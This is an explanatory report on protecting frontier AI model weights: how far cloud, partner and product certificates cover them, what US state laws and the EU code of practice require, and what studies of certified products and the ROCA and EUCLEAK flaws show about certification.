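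On the rented servers, the cloud provider may have an excellent certificate for its data centers, but it does not cover customers' mistakes in their own settings. RAND cites a catalogue of security incidents among customers of Amazon's cloud with dozens of examples of unintended access to sensitive data, many caused by misconfiguration. The auditors who certify the developer can examine its settings, but they have to rely on the provider's certificate or audit report for the provider's staff and firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that trusted administrators could abuse their access to steal models, and on rented servers some of those administrators work for the provider.

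Neither certificate may cover some security tasks. Suppose the developer shuts down a rented replica and the provider gives the server to another customer. The developer may assume that the provider wipes the disk and the accelerator's memory, while the provider's terms may leave part of that work to the customer. Each could pass its own audit while traces of the weights remained on the machine. A written division of duties, like the customer responsibility matrix that CMMC requires, would reveal the gap if someone compared the two parties' duties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises customers to get a provider's certificate or audit report, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise them with the provider. A developer that rents servers should do the same, looking for gaps that affect its weights.

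The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reads the NIST draft as making operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for security, with most of the emphasis on operators. For the weights, that emphasis would leave out a good deal, because the operator can't decide how many replicas the developer should run, which engineers may log in or when a copy is no longer needed.

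RAND's SL3 rules bar the developer from storing weights or their keys on machines shared with other organizations, as cloud machines commonly are. They also require the cloud network to be one dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud. At SL4, weights have to be on physically separate systems with tightly managed connections. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet that requirement, though a more specialized service might. To bring all 240 copies to SL4, the developer might have to move the 60 rented replicas or negotiate special terms for them.

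The developer has even less control when a cloud company hosts the model as its own service. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several developers. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider, which the provider can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it also means the developer's auditors can't log in to see who has access to the weights, so they have to rely on Amazon's evidence.

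A cloud company may still be able to use an encryption key that its customer manages. For example, a customer can adapt a model on Bedrock and encrypt the result with a key it manages, but AWS states that Bedrock then creates a grant that lets it access and use that key. The service could hardly run the model without that access, but an assessor who reads "customer-managed key" in a security plan should ask who else can use the key.

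SL3 may not allow such hosting. One of RAND's rules for that level bars third-party services from accessing the weights, which on a strict reading excludes both hosted models and most partner sites. Another requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights to have security as strong as the developer's, which suggests that some suppliers are allowed access. A certification scheme would have to choose between these rules. The stricter one would be easier to check, but it would prevent developers from selling their best models through other companies' clouds.

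### The partner's twenty copies

A partner that runs the model on its own site usually wants to keep its data there too. Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes one such product, which lets customers run Gemini models on their own hardware, connected to their local network. SC Media reports that early adopters of Gemini on Google's on-premises platform included several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI.

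The customer owns the machines, so Google runs the models inside confidential virtual machines to keep the weights from the customer's administrators. The software runs only on hardware configurations that Google has certified. Here "certified" means that Google has approved the hardware for its own product, not that an independent laboratory has found that the product resists attack. Google also requires a constant internet connection for remote attestation, which lets it keep checking the virtual machines and the software around them. The platform also comes in an air-gapped version for sites with no outside connection, and an assessor would need to find out what replaces those checks there.

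Remote attestation could also help the developer in the example keep count of running copies. If 20 replicas should report in and only 19 do, or a twenty-first appears, the developer can investigate. But attestation covers only running software, so it would not reveal that an administrator had copied an encrypted disk and stored the copy offline.

A product certificate is especially valuable at a partner's site, because the developer can't choose the administrators there. Its weak point is physical access. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security claims for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks, and that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor rather than on the accelerator itself. A partner's staff could spend months alone with the machines. The Security Target would have to assume that the staff don't tamper with the machines,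 and someone would have to check that assumption at the partner's site.

The partner's own ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may not do this. The partner would lose much less than the developer if someone stole the weights, so it could reasonably rate its own customer records as critical and the developer's weights as ordinary licensed software. The standard requires organizations to consider their contractual duties, so the developer's best tool is the contract, which can require the partner to name the weights as an asset, include all 20 servers in the scope of its certificate, report any move or extra copy, and admit the developer's assessors.

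Attackers use weaker companies to reach stronger ones. RAND recounts that in the breach of the US retailer Target, attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach customers' data. That contractor had only a connection to the valuable data, whereas the partner has 20 complete copies of the model's weights, so a thief who broke in there would not need to attack the developer.

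The partner also has to delete its copies when the contract ends. The developer can't see every backup disk in the partner's building, and an assessor who visited a year earlier can't confirm what has happened since. If the disks hold only encrypted weights and the developer controls the key, the developer can make every remaining copy unreadable by withholding the key, unless someone copied the decrypted weights from memory while the model was running.

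## What AI developers' certificates cover today and what laws will require

AI developers set the scope of the certificates they hold today, and so decide how many copies of their model weights each certificate covers. Their public pages describe that scope mostly in terms of the services they sell.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a page updated on 28 July, lists eight products for businesses and institutions against three audit programs: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001, and ISO/IEC 27701, a companion standard on privacy. (A Type 2 report covers how controls worked over a period of months rather than on a single day.) OpenAI ticks all three for six products: ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers, the API, and the coding assistant Codex. It ticks two each for ChatGPT Business and Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents. The page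 does not list the free version of ChatGPT.

Two other OpenAI pages, the certificate notice on its *Trust Portal* and *Security & privacy*, list only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu under ISO/IEC 27001. The notice is undated, so OpenAI may have added the other products later. A hospital that wanted to rely on the certificate would have to read it to check that it covers ChatGPT for Healthcare.

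Anthropic's help page is less specific. It lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI responsibly) and SOC 2 for the company's commercial products, without stating the scope of any of them. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) gives some indication of what the SOC 2 assessment covers. It certifies two Anthropic services, Claude for Enterprise and the API, until April 2029, and describes both as running in a "production environment" that SOC 2 auditors have assessed.

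xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes even less. In its developer documentation, xAI reports SOC 2 Type 2 compliance and offers details to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* also includes a security questionnaire for xAI's chatbot, Grok, in which a provider describes its own controls by answering yes, no or not applicable.

| Developer | Certificate or report | What the public pages name |
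|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 | The API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu in the certificate notice; at least six products on the July 2026 page |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, July 2025 to June 2026 | The API and business versions of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Consumer and business products, and models |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Commercial products, with no scope stated |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types I and II | Commercial products; the production environment for Claude for Enterprise and the API |
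| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management system |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | No scope without a confidentiality agreement |

### How a management system turns into a list of products

ISO/IEC 27001 certifies an organization's management system, but a customer who reads these pages would think it certifies a list of products. OpenAI's certificate notice correctly describes a management system that conforms to the standard for three services. The introduction to the same portal is less precise, stating that "our products are also ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified." No laboratory attacked a fixed version of ChatGPT Enterprise for this certificate, though a reader of that sentence might suppose one had.

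The product list is still useful to the customers it is meant for. A bank that buys ChatGPT Enterprise wants to know who can read its prompts, so it asks whether the controls around that service have passed an audit. The Texas document addresses the same concern, noting that Anthropic keeps each organization's data separate and does not use it for training. Customers worry about their own data. They have much less reason to ask about a checkpoint on a research server, since a thief who copied it would not have their prompts.

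The certificates cover some copies of the weights. A service has to load a model to answer requests, so Anthropic's production environment must contain running copies, and SOC 2 auditors have assessed controls there. In the earlier example of a developer with 240 copies, a similar scope would cover the 200 that serve the public.

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic pages described above mentions a training cluster, a research environment or a store of weights. The auditors may still have checked controls that protect those places, because a control can protect more than the service that brought it into scope. For example, if a developer certifies only its API but uses one login system for all its staff, an auditor who confirms that departing employees lose their accounts has also checked a control that protects the training cluster. But the auditor would have no particular reason to check whether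 the cluster also accepts an old password that bypasses the login system.

A list of certified products can leave out much of a certificate's scope, as an example from another industry shows. The audit firm Schellman issued an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to OneTrust, which makes privacy and compliance software. The certificate's scope statement begins with OneTrust's software products and also includes its research and development, sales, marketing, professional services and administrative departments.

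OpenAI's full certificate might likewise include its research department, or it might not. A buyer should check the certificate, which OpenAI offers for public viewing, and a document listed on its portal as "ISO SoA", presumably the Statement of Applicability. These may not settle the question, because a Statement of Applicability lists controls rather than machines, and a control such as "access rights" could apply to a cluster that neither document mentions.

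OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 entry is the only one in the table that explicitly mentions models. But the standard is about how a company governs its AI, and protection against theft is at most a small part of it. When Anthropic (2025) announced its own certificate, also from Schellman, it described policies for ethical, secure and accountable development, tests that systems behave as intended, transparency toward users, and clear responsibilities. A developer could do all of this well and still have an unrecorded model checkpoint on a laptop.

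### Two hypothetical breaches

Two hypothetical breaches show what each kind of assessment would examine. Neither exposes any model weights.

In the first, intruders exploit a flaw in software that an AI developer bought from another company. They get into the developer's business systems and read salary records, internal messages and some customers' account details.

A laboratory testing the developer's serving software would not look at this route. One testing the purchased software might, but only in the configuration the maker submitted. An organization audit fits better because it covers suppliers and access rights. But if its scope followed a product list like OpenAI's, the auditors could skip the salary system, although customers' account details would be harder to leave out. The auditors also would not have to try the attack unless the audit included a penetration test of the whole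 company.

An assessor who started from the weights would ask whether an intruder in the business systems could reach a machine that holds the weights. If not, the salary system would be out of scope, as it should be for a certificate about weights. Internal messages are less clear-cut because engineers sometimes paste passwords into chats. CMMC examines an outside provider's services even if they hold only security data such as passwords. Under that rule, a messaging service could be in scope even if nobody ever sent a checkpoint through it.

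In the second, an engineer with a clean record hides a recording device in the conference room where the developer's executives meet. The engineer's job may or may not involve access to the weights.

Product certification provides almost no protection against a hidden microphone. An organization audit would cover background checks, physical security and the rules for sensitive meetings, if the executive offices were in scope. Even a thorough audit might not stop an employee who passes every check and has a good reason to be in the building. A certification scoped to protect model weights would normally leave out conference rooms, because someone spying there would get ideas rather than terabytes of data. Those rooms would matter more in a scheme to protect algorithmic insights, which people can reveal in conversation.

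In this case, as with every engineer, an asset-based assessor should also ask how much of the weights the engineer could copy alone. An investigation that found no sign of a leak would not answer that question, because the engineer might have had access and not used it.

### Three state laws with one clause about weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do mention the weights. Unlike Section 1513, which covers only AI systems that the US Department of Defense acquires, these laws apply to large developers whoever their customers are. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

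The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company uses cybersecurity to stop insiders and outsiders from altering or moving "unreleased model weights" without permission.

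The law therefore binds the company, covers all its frontier models, and makes the framework the document that outsiders can read. The developer can leave its research department out of an ISO/IEC 27001 scope but not out of the framework, because the clause applies to unreleased weights without specifying where they are. In this respect the law works like an asset-based scope. It also starts with the part of the developer's operations that the product certificates don't name.

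Under the definitions, the 10²⁶ operations include any later fine-tuning, so a researcher's modified version of a covered model is also a frontier model. An early checkpoint may not be one, because the developer may have saved it before the training run passed the threshold.

The word "unreleased" is harder to interpret, and the definitions do not explain it. It could mean weights that the developer has not published for anyone to download. The clause would then cover a model offered to the public through an API, because customers do not receive its weights. Or it could mean the weights of models that have not yet launched, in which case the clause would not cover the 200 public replicas in the earlier example. The first reading fits the wording better. It also fits the danger, because a thief gains as much from a launched model as from an unlaunched one of equal ability. Even on the first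 reading, it is unclear whether the clause covers the partner's 20 copies, since the developer has given those weights to another company.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the clause but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

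That penalty gives developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them a reason to write them vaguely. A developer that promises to let no more than 20 people copy the weights gives the attorney general a number to check, so it risks much more than one that promises "appropriate access controls." New York's act counters this by requiring detail, though it does not define how much is enough.

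None of the three laws sets a minimum strength for protecting model weights. A developer must explain in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards, so it could adopt one of RAND's security levels or cite a certificate. It could also explain that it has chosen weaker protection.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

A developer's description of its safety protocols is more useful if someone checks it, but neither California's law nor New York's requires annual outside audits of whether developers follow their own protocols. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of California's bill did require such audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would regulate third-party verifiers.

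Illinois kept the idea. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is called, large developers must publish their frameworks from 1 January 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year from the same date. (A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.)

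The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that requires it to follow its framework, which means comparing the company's conduct with its own promises. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

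The Illinois audit is an organization audit, but control over its scope is divided unusually. The legislature applies the framework to every frontier model, while the developer decides how strong the security must be. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the developer chooses where the rules apply and, largely, how strict they are. CMMC sets both for defense contractors, though a contractor can affect where the rules apply by limiting where CUI spreads. An Illinois auditor who finds a checkpoint on a laptop could report a deviation if the developer's framework promised to keep checkpoints in a central store, but might have nothing to report otherwise.

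The act's rules on auditors' financial independence are fairly strict. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The rules on expertise suit the security of model weights less well. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but the act does not separately require anyone who knows how to break into a data center.

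Limited access could also restrict the audit. The auditor is entitled to see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require that these be read on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking, which is sensible when the materials describe how to reach the weights. The act does not expressly let auditors test systems or inspect machines belonging to a cloud provider or partner. Auditors could argue that "materials" includes system records, but under a narrow reading they would have only documents and interviews.

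Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, and another clause exempts any unredacted version it receives from public-records requests. The developer may remove whatever would endanger its cybersecurity or reveal trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of redaction and justify it as far as it safely can. It may well remove findings about model weights. A customer may therefore learn that a developer "substantially complied" without learning which machines the auditors examined.

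Staff may be able to report some of what an auditor misses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates to the employees who use it, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. An employee who knows about a stray checkpoint could report it there. But the act defines "covered employee" narrowly, as a person responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an employee who knows about the checkpoint may not qualify.

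### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply. The act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

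The code applies to models, and the recitals exclude AI systems, the finished services built around them. The recitals also extend the provider's duties over the model's whole life, including development before and after it goes on sale, so the training cluster is as relevant as the API. This avoids the American uncertainty over "unreleased" weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarizes the security duty as adequate cybersecurity for both the models and their physical infrastructure, to prevent unauthorized release, access or theft. It also lists insider risks as something the chapter addresses.

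The code still gives providers considerable freedom over how strong their security is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate security measures depend on a specified "Security Goal". Two providers with different goals could both follow the code and protect their weights against quite different attackers.

Outside checking of security is weaker in the EU than in Illinois. The European Commission's code (2025) calls for internal assurance and, "as appropriate", external assurance that a provider's risk management is adequate. The assurance goes to the provider's own board or a similar body, not to customers. Larger providers can show that they have met this part of the code by, among other steps, having an executive who does not also run research or products monitor risk management. That reduces one conflict of interest, but the executive still works for the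 company. The EU's proposed cyber-posture certificate could eventually add an outside assessor.

| Law or code | What it asks about weights | Who checks | When a theft of weights needs reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | How the developer approaches securing unreleased weights | No required audit | Within 15 days, if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, in detail | No required audit | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
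| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California, from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| EU code of practice | Adequate security for models and their infrastructure throughout the model's life | The provider, with external assurance "as appropriate" | Within 5 days, if it is a serious breach |

The last column shows the largest practical difference. All three states count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the stolen model goes on to cause catastrophic harm. A foreign intelligence agency could copy a model and use it quietly without causing either. The EU code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. A developer that had signed the code would have to report such a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware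 that its model was involved, but might not have to report it to any of the three states.

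## Whether certificates go with fewer flaws and breaches

Supporters of product certification and supporters of organization certification each believe their kind of certificate is better evidence of security. Researchers can test both beliefs against records of flaws and breaches. If the certificates work, certified products should have fewer or milder flaws than similar uncertified products, and certified companies should lose data less often than similar uncertified companies. The records are much better for products, because the Common Criteria scheme publishes documents about the products it certifies and people who find a flaw in a product often announce it. Companies often keep their audit reports private and have good reasons to keep quiet about breaches.

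### Matching certificates to known flaws

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that collects the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate and looks for known flaws in the certified products. The software found 5,356 certificates, 1,631 of them still active. It also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the researchers analyzed flaws only in products certified under the Common Criteria.

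The researchers took data on flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database, which records the vendor, product and version that each publicly known flaw affects. Certificates don't use the database's product names, so the software matches them to entries approximately, requiring the same vendor, matching main version numbers and a very similar product name. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 percent of the matches were correct.

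The software linked 3,114 flaws to 362 certificates, or about 7 percent of the total. But it found a matching product entry for only 684 certificates, and more than half of those had at least one known flaw. The true share is probably between these figures. The lower figure misses the many flaws that the database leaves out, while the higher one may be inflated because some products may be in the database only because somebody found a flaw in them.

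About 59 percent of the flaws became public after the product received its certificate. The other 41 percent were already public, but the maker may have patched them in the certified copy, and the public documents seldom show whether it did. The most common types were programming mistakes that are also common in open-source software, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or failing to check input. The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified products have fewer of these mistakes.

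### Higher levels and milder flaws

Janovsky and colleagues compared certified products with each other. They calculated how closely the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) and nine of the separate requirements behind it correlated with the number of known flaws and with their average severity. A correlation of −1 would mean that products with higher levels always had fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table shows the correlations for the EAL and four of the nine requirements.

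| Requirement | What it covers | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL | Overall thoroughness of the evaluation | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN | How hard the evaluators try to break the product | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| ALC_CMC | How the developer keeps track of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| ATE_COV | How much of the product the developer's tests cover | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
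| ALC_FLR | How the developer receives and fixes reports of flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with a higher EAL did not have fewer known flaws. Some of the individual requirements were associated with fewer flaws, but the difference was small enough for a buyer to ignore. The requirements were more strongly associated with severity. Six of the nine went with milder flaws, and AVA_VAN accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in how products ranked on severity. This is the best statistical evidence for product certification, because a thief who wants model weights needs a serious flaw and gains little from many trivial ones.

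The evidence still doesn't show that evaluation makes flaws milder. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw, which leaves out most of the sample. The correlations also don't adjust for the type of product. If makers of small, simple devices tend to choose higher evaluation levels than makers of large programs, the devices' flaws might be milder for reasons unrelated to the evaluation.

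The ALC_FLR row suggests that flaw counts can mislead. Products with higher levels on this requirement had slightly more known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues looked only for negative correlations, so they did not report this as a finding, but their figures imply that a test in the other direction would have been significant. This is probably because a maker with a good procedure for handling reports receives more of them and publishes the results, which makes it look worse on a simple count than a maker that ignores reports.

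The study also had to leave out smartcards because their makers rarely use the public database. A follow-up study, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues' *Chain of trust* (2024), reports that smartcards account for 72 percent of the active certificates at EAL 4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the products that laboratories examine most thoroughly.

Another difficulty is that the software counts flaws even in parts of a product that the maker excluded from the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues think this matches what buyers expect. They describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. A flaw in that connection would still leave a buyer vulnerable after connecting the camera to an ordinary office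 network, though defenders of the scheme could reply that the flaw would not be evidence about the quality of the laboratory's work.

Makers can also use such boundaries after certification. The researchers read 25 official updates to certificates for products with newly known flaws. In several, the flaws were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasons were given in a confidential document. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified, three years before the update.

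### How ROCA got through

Smartcards have also had serious flaws, and the best-known one survived high-level certification. In 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and elsewhere found that chips made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys, a flaw that became known as ROCA. Some of the affected devices had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and others had Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5 or above.

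The keys were for RSA, a common method of encrypting messages and signing documents. A device that makes an RSA key picks two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can impersonate the key's owner. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are well chosen and large enough.

Finding large primes is slow work for the small processor on a smartcard. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues explain in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Infineon's software library used only primes of the form

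p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on) and is the same for every key of a given size, so only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, p is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62. The device therefore chose from about 2⁹⁹ primes, whereas a 256-bit number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

Trying all 2⁹⁹ possibilities is still hopeless, but a method the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can recover a whole prime from about half of its bits. An attacker who guesses a correctly knows the remainder when p is divided by M, which is far more information than the method needs. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. This left just enough information for Coppersmith's method and required few enough guesses to make the attack practical.

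The web page that announced the flaw, Nemec, Sys and colleagues' *ROCA* (2017), put the cost of breaking a key in rented computing time at $40 to $80 for 1024 bits and $20,000 to $40,000 for 2048 bits, the most common size. An attacker needed only the public key, not access to the device. Weak keys were also easy to recognize. A normal RSA public key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11, but Infineon's always left 1 or 10. Similar checks with other small primes identify the weak keys in microseconds, with practically no false alarms.

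The library had been in certified devices since at least 2012, so the flaw lasted at least five years. The researchers found it at the end of January 2017, told Infineon on 1 February and announced it on 16 October without giving the details. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas of the attack within a day of the announcement and had working attack software within a week, as they describe in *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017). They guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years before, because a 2016 paper had already shown that Infineon's keys were not random. They had no direct evidence of this, but someone who quietly forged a signature would have left little evidence.

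### What the certificate had covered

Infineon stated that Germany's BSI had certified its "Fast Prime" function and that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness or found one during certification. Schubert (2017), in *ROCA*, a post for the security company RSA, argued that the evaluation had never covered the method's security. In Schubert's view, a laboratory checks whether the maker has implemented a function securely, not whether the function is a good idea. Ansper (2017) gave much the same explanation in a presentation in Estonia.

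Both accounts may be right. A laboratory could have confirmed that the code followed the design while nobody questioned the design's mathematics. Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had ever required Infineon to justify how it generated primes, or had received a justification and missed the mistake. Either answer would reflect badly on a scheme that buyers use because they can't check such things themselves.

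The grading of attacks may have made matters worse. It counts inside knowledge as an obstacle for the attacker, so a maker gains by keeping its design secret. The discoverers of ROCA, quoted by Bernstein and Lange, complained that rewarding secrecy can increase the damage because outsiders take longer to find a flaw. If Infineon had published its method, an academic cryptographer might have noticed the problem before the company sold millions of chips.

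The ROCA flaw was in the chip's own cryptography, which a product laboratory should be best at checking. Objections to product certification usually concern what it leaves out, such as dishonest administrators or an unguarded building. An organization audit would probably have done no better at catching ROCA. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors at Infineon might have confirmed that engineers reviewed each other's designs, but they would have had no reason to test the chip's public keys for the flaw by dividing them by numbers such as 11.

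### Tracing the affected cards

Certificates should at least have helped users find out whether they had a vulnerable product. Estonians use their identity cards to vote, sign contracts and pay taxes online. In June 2017 EU countries received a warning that originated in Austria. It named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not realize its own cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

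Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from that warning using only certification documents. The certificates of the two products named in the warning led them to certificates for two versions of an Infineon chip. More than a hundred other certificates referred to those chips, but the Estonian card's did not, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same flawed library. To find the card, they had to start from the library's version number, which the warning did not give, and look for every chip that contained that version.

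The public databases were not much help either. The vulnerability database initially listed the affected security chips in laptops but omitted most of the affected smartcards. Searching the Common Criteria website for the library's name found 3 certificates, and searching for its version number found 32. The researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Such a reference doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing what they were looking for.

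On 4 November Estonia disabled the digital certificates on more than 760,000 cards, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). (A digital certificate links a key to a person and is unrelated to security certification.) Infineon's library was in read-only memory, so nobody could repair it on cards already in use. Luckily, Estonia's cards also contained other cryptographic software, which let people renew their certificates from home with a different kind of key. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimated that the flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide. It also reported that official channels and vendors had failed to warn the country, which learned what it needed from the researchers.

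Protection for model weights could fail in the same way. Infineon also made trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that store a computer's keys and record which software it has started. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable TPMs in 10 of the 41 laptop models they examined. They noted that an attacker who broke a TPM's attestation key could forge the TPM's report of which software had started, and so run altered software unnoticed. If the key manager in a system that serves a model releases the keys to the weights based on such reports, the attacker would receive those keys.

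### A dozen chips under hundreds of certificates

ROCA spread so widely because makers build certified products from other certified products. *Chain of trust* examined 2,712 references among 5,394 certificates to see how common this is. One certificate may refer to another because its product contains the other product or is a newer version of it. Two researchers labeled 400 references by hand, and software trained on those labels classified the rest with about 90 percent accuracy.

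About 62 percent of certified smartcards reused a component from another certified product, compared with 3 percent of products unrelated to smartcards. Seventy-seven products depended, directly or indirectly, on an Infineon chip from 2012 with the ROCA flaw, more than on any other component. In November 2023, the ten most heavily used components affected 23 percent of all smartcards with valid certificates. The researchers read 245 of the references to such components by hand and found that 69 percent meant the product contained the entire component, so a serious flaw would probably spread to the product. They excluded the largest cluster, 707 connected products, because it was too big to check by hand. In a journal version with almost 6,000 certificates, *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (2025), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues again found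 that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on about a dozen components.

These numbers suggest a risk in nesting product certificates inside a larger assessment. If most AI developers bought the same certified accelerator, one mistake in its evaluation could expose them all at once, even though each developer's assessors had accepted the certificate in good faith. The researchers defend the practice, arguing that explicit references let people trace a flaw from one product to the next. Operating systems, which are far more complex than smartcards, seldom refer to certified components, so their users usually can't trace flaws this way.

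Repeated evaluation doesn't necessarily catch what one laboratory missed. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab revealed EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Those evaluations may not have been 80 independent searches for the flaw, because an evaluation of a finished product can reuse earlier results for its components. EUCLEAK is also much harder to exploit than ROCA, because an attacker needs expensive equipment, considerable skill and a few minutes with the device itself.

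BSI then issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A BSI spokesperson said manufacturers inform their own customers about such problems where necessary, which is roughly the arrangement that had failed Estonia.

In another case, the component may have been sound but used incorrectly. Researchers who discovered a group of flaws called Minerva traced one of them from a certified smartcard to the certified cryptographic library inside it. The library's Security Target described two sets of functions, one protected against attackers who measure the chip's behavior and one that was faster but unprotected. The card's maker had probably used the unprotected set by mistake.

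### Certified companies

A good chip also doesn't help if the people who load its keys are careless. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs found that several Estonian identity cards belonging to different people contained the same private key, so those people could impersonate each other. The mistake happened when the keys were loaded onto the cards. A laboratory testing a sample card would have found nothing wrong, but an auditor watching the keys being loaded might have noticed.

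Cases like this support the argument for certifying organizations, but researchers have much less evidence that certified organizations suffer fewer breaches. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major data breaches from 2014 to 2015 and 2019 to 2024. It concludes that ISO/IEC 27001's controls on access, operations and suppliers matter most for preventing breaches.

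It is difficult to judge the certificate by studying only organizations that were breached. Suppose that 10 of 40 breached organizations were certified. If a tenth of all comparable organizations are certified, the certified ones suffered breaches three times as often as the rest. If half are certified, they suffered them only a third as often. To tell which is true, a researcher would need to know how many certified and uncertified organizations had no breach. The thesis's finding about controls is more useful, since it suggests where an auditor should look first.

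Surveys of certified companies also can't show how those companies would have fared without the certificate. Mirtsch (2021) surveyed 125 companies in Germany with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates about why they adopted the standard, what effects they experienced and what got in their way. Their answers help explain why companies want the certificate, but managers who have spent months preparing for an audit may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

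Other researchers have studied share prices using the "abnormal return", the part of a share's price change around an announcement that wider market movements don't explain. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose by a statistically significant amount. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) used an international sample and instead found significant negative returns after companies became compliant.

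Investors might welcome a certificate because it wins customers, or dislike it because it costs money or makes them wonder what went wrong before. None of those reactions depends on whether breaking in has become harder. Even a rise in both studies would have shown only that investors valued the certificate.

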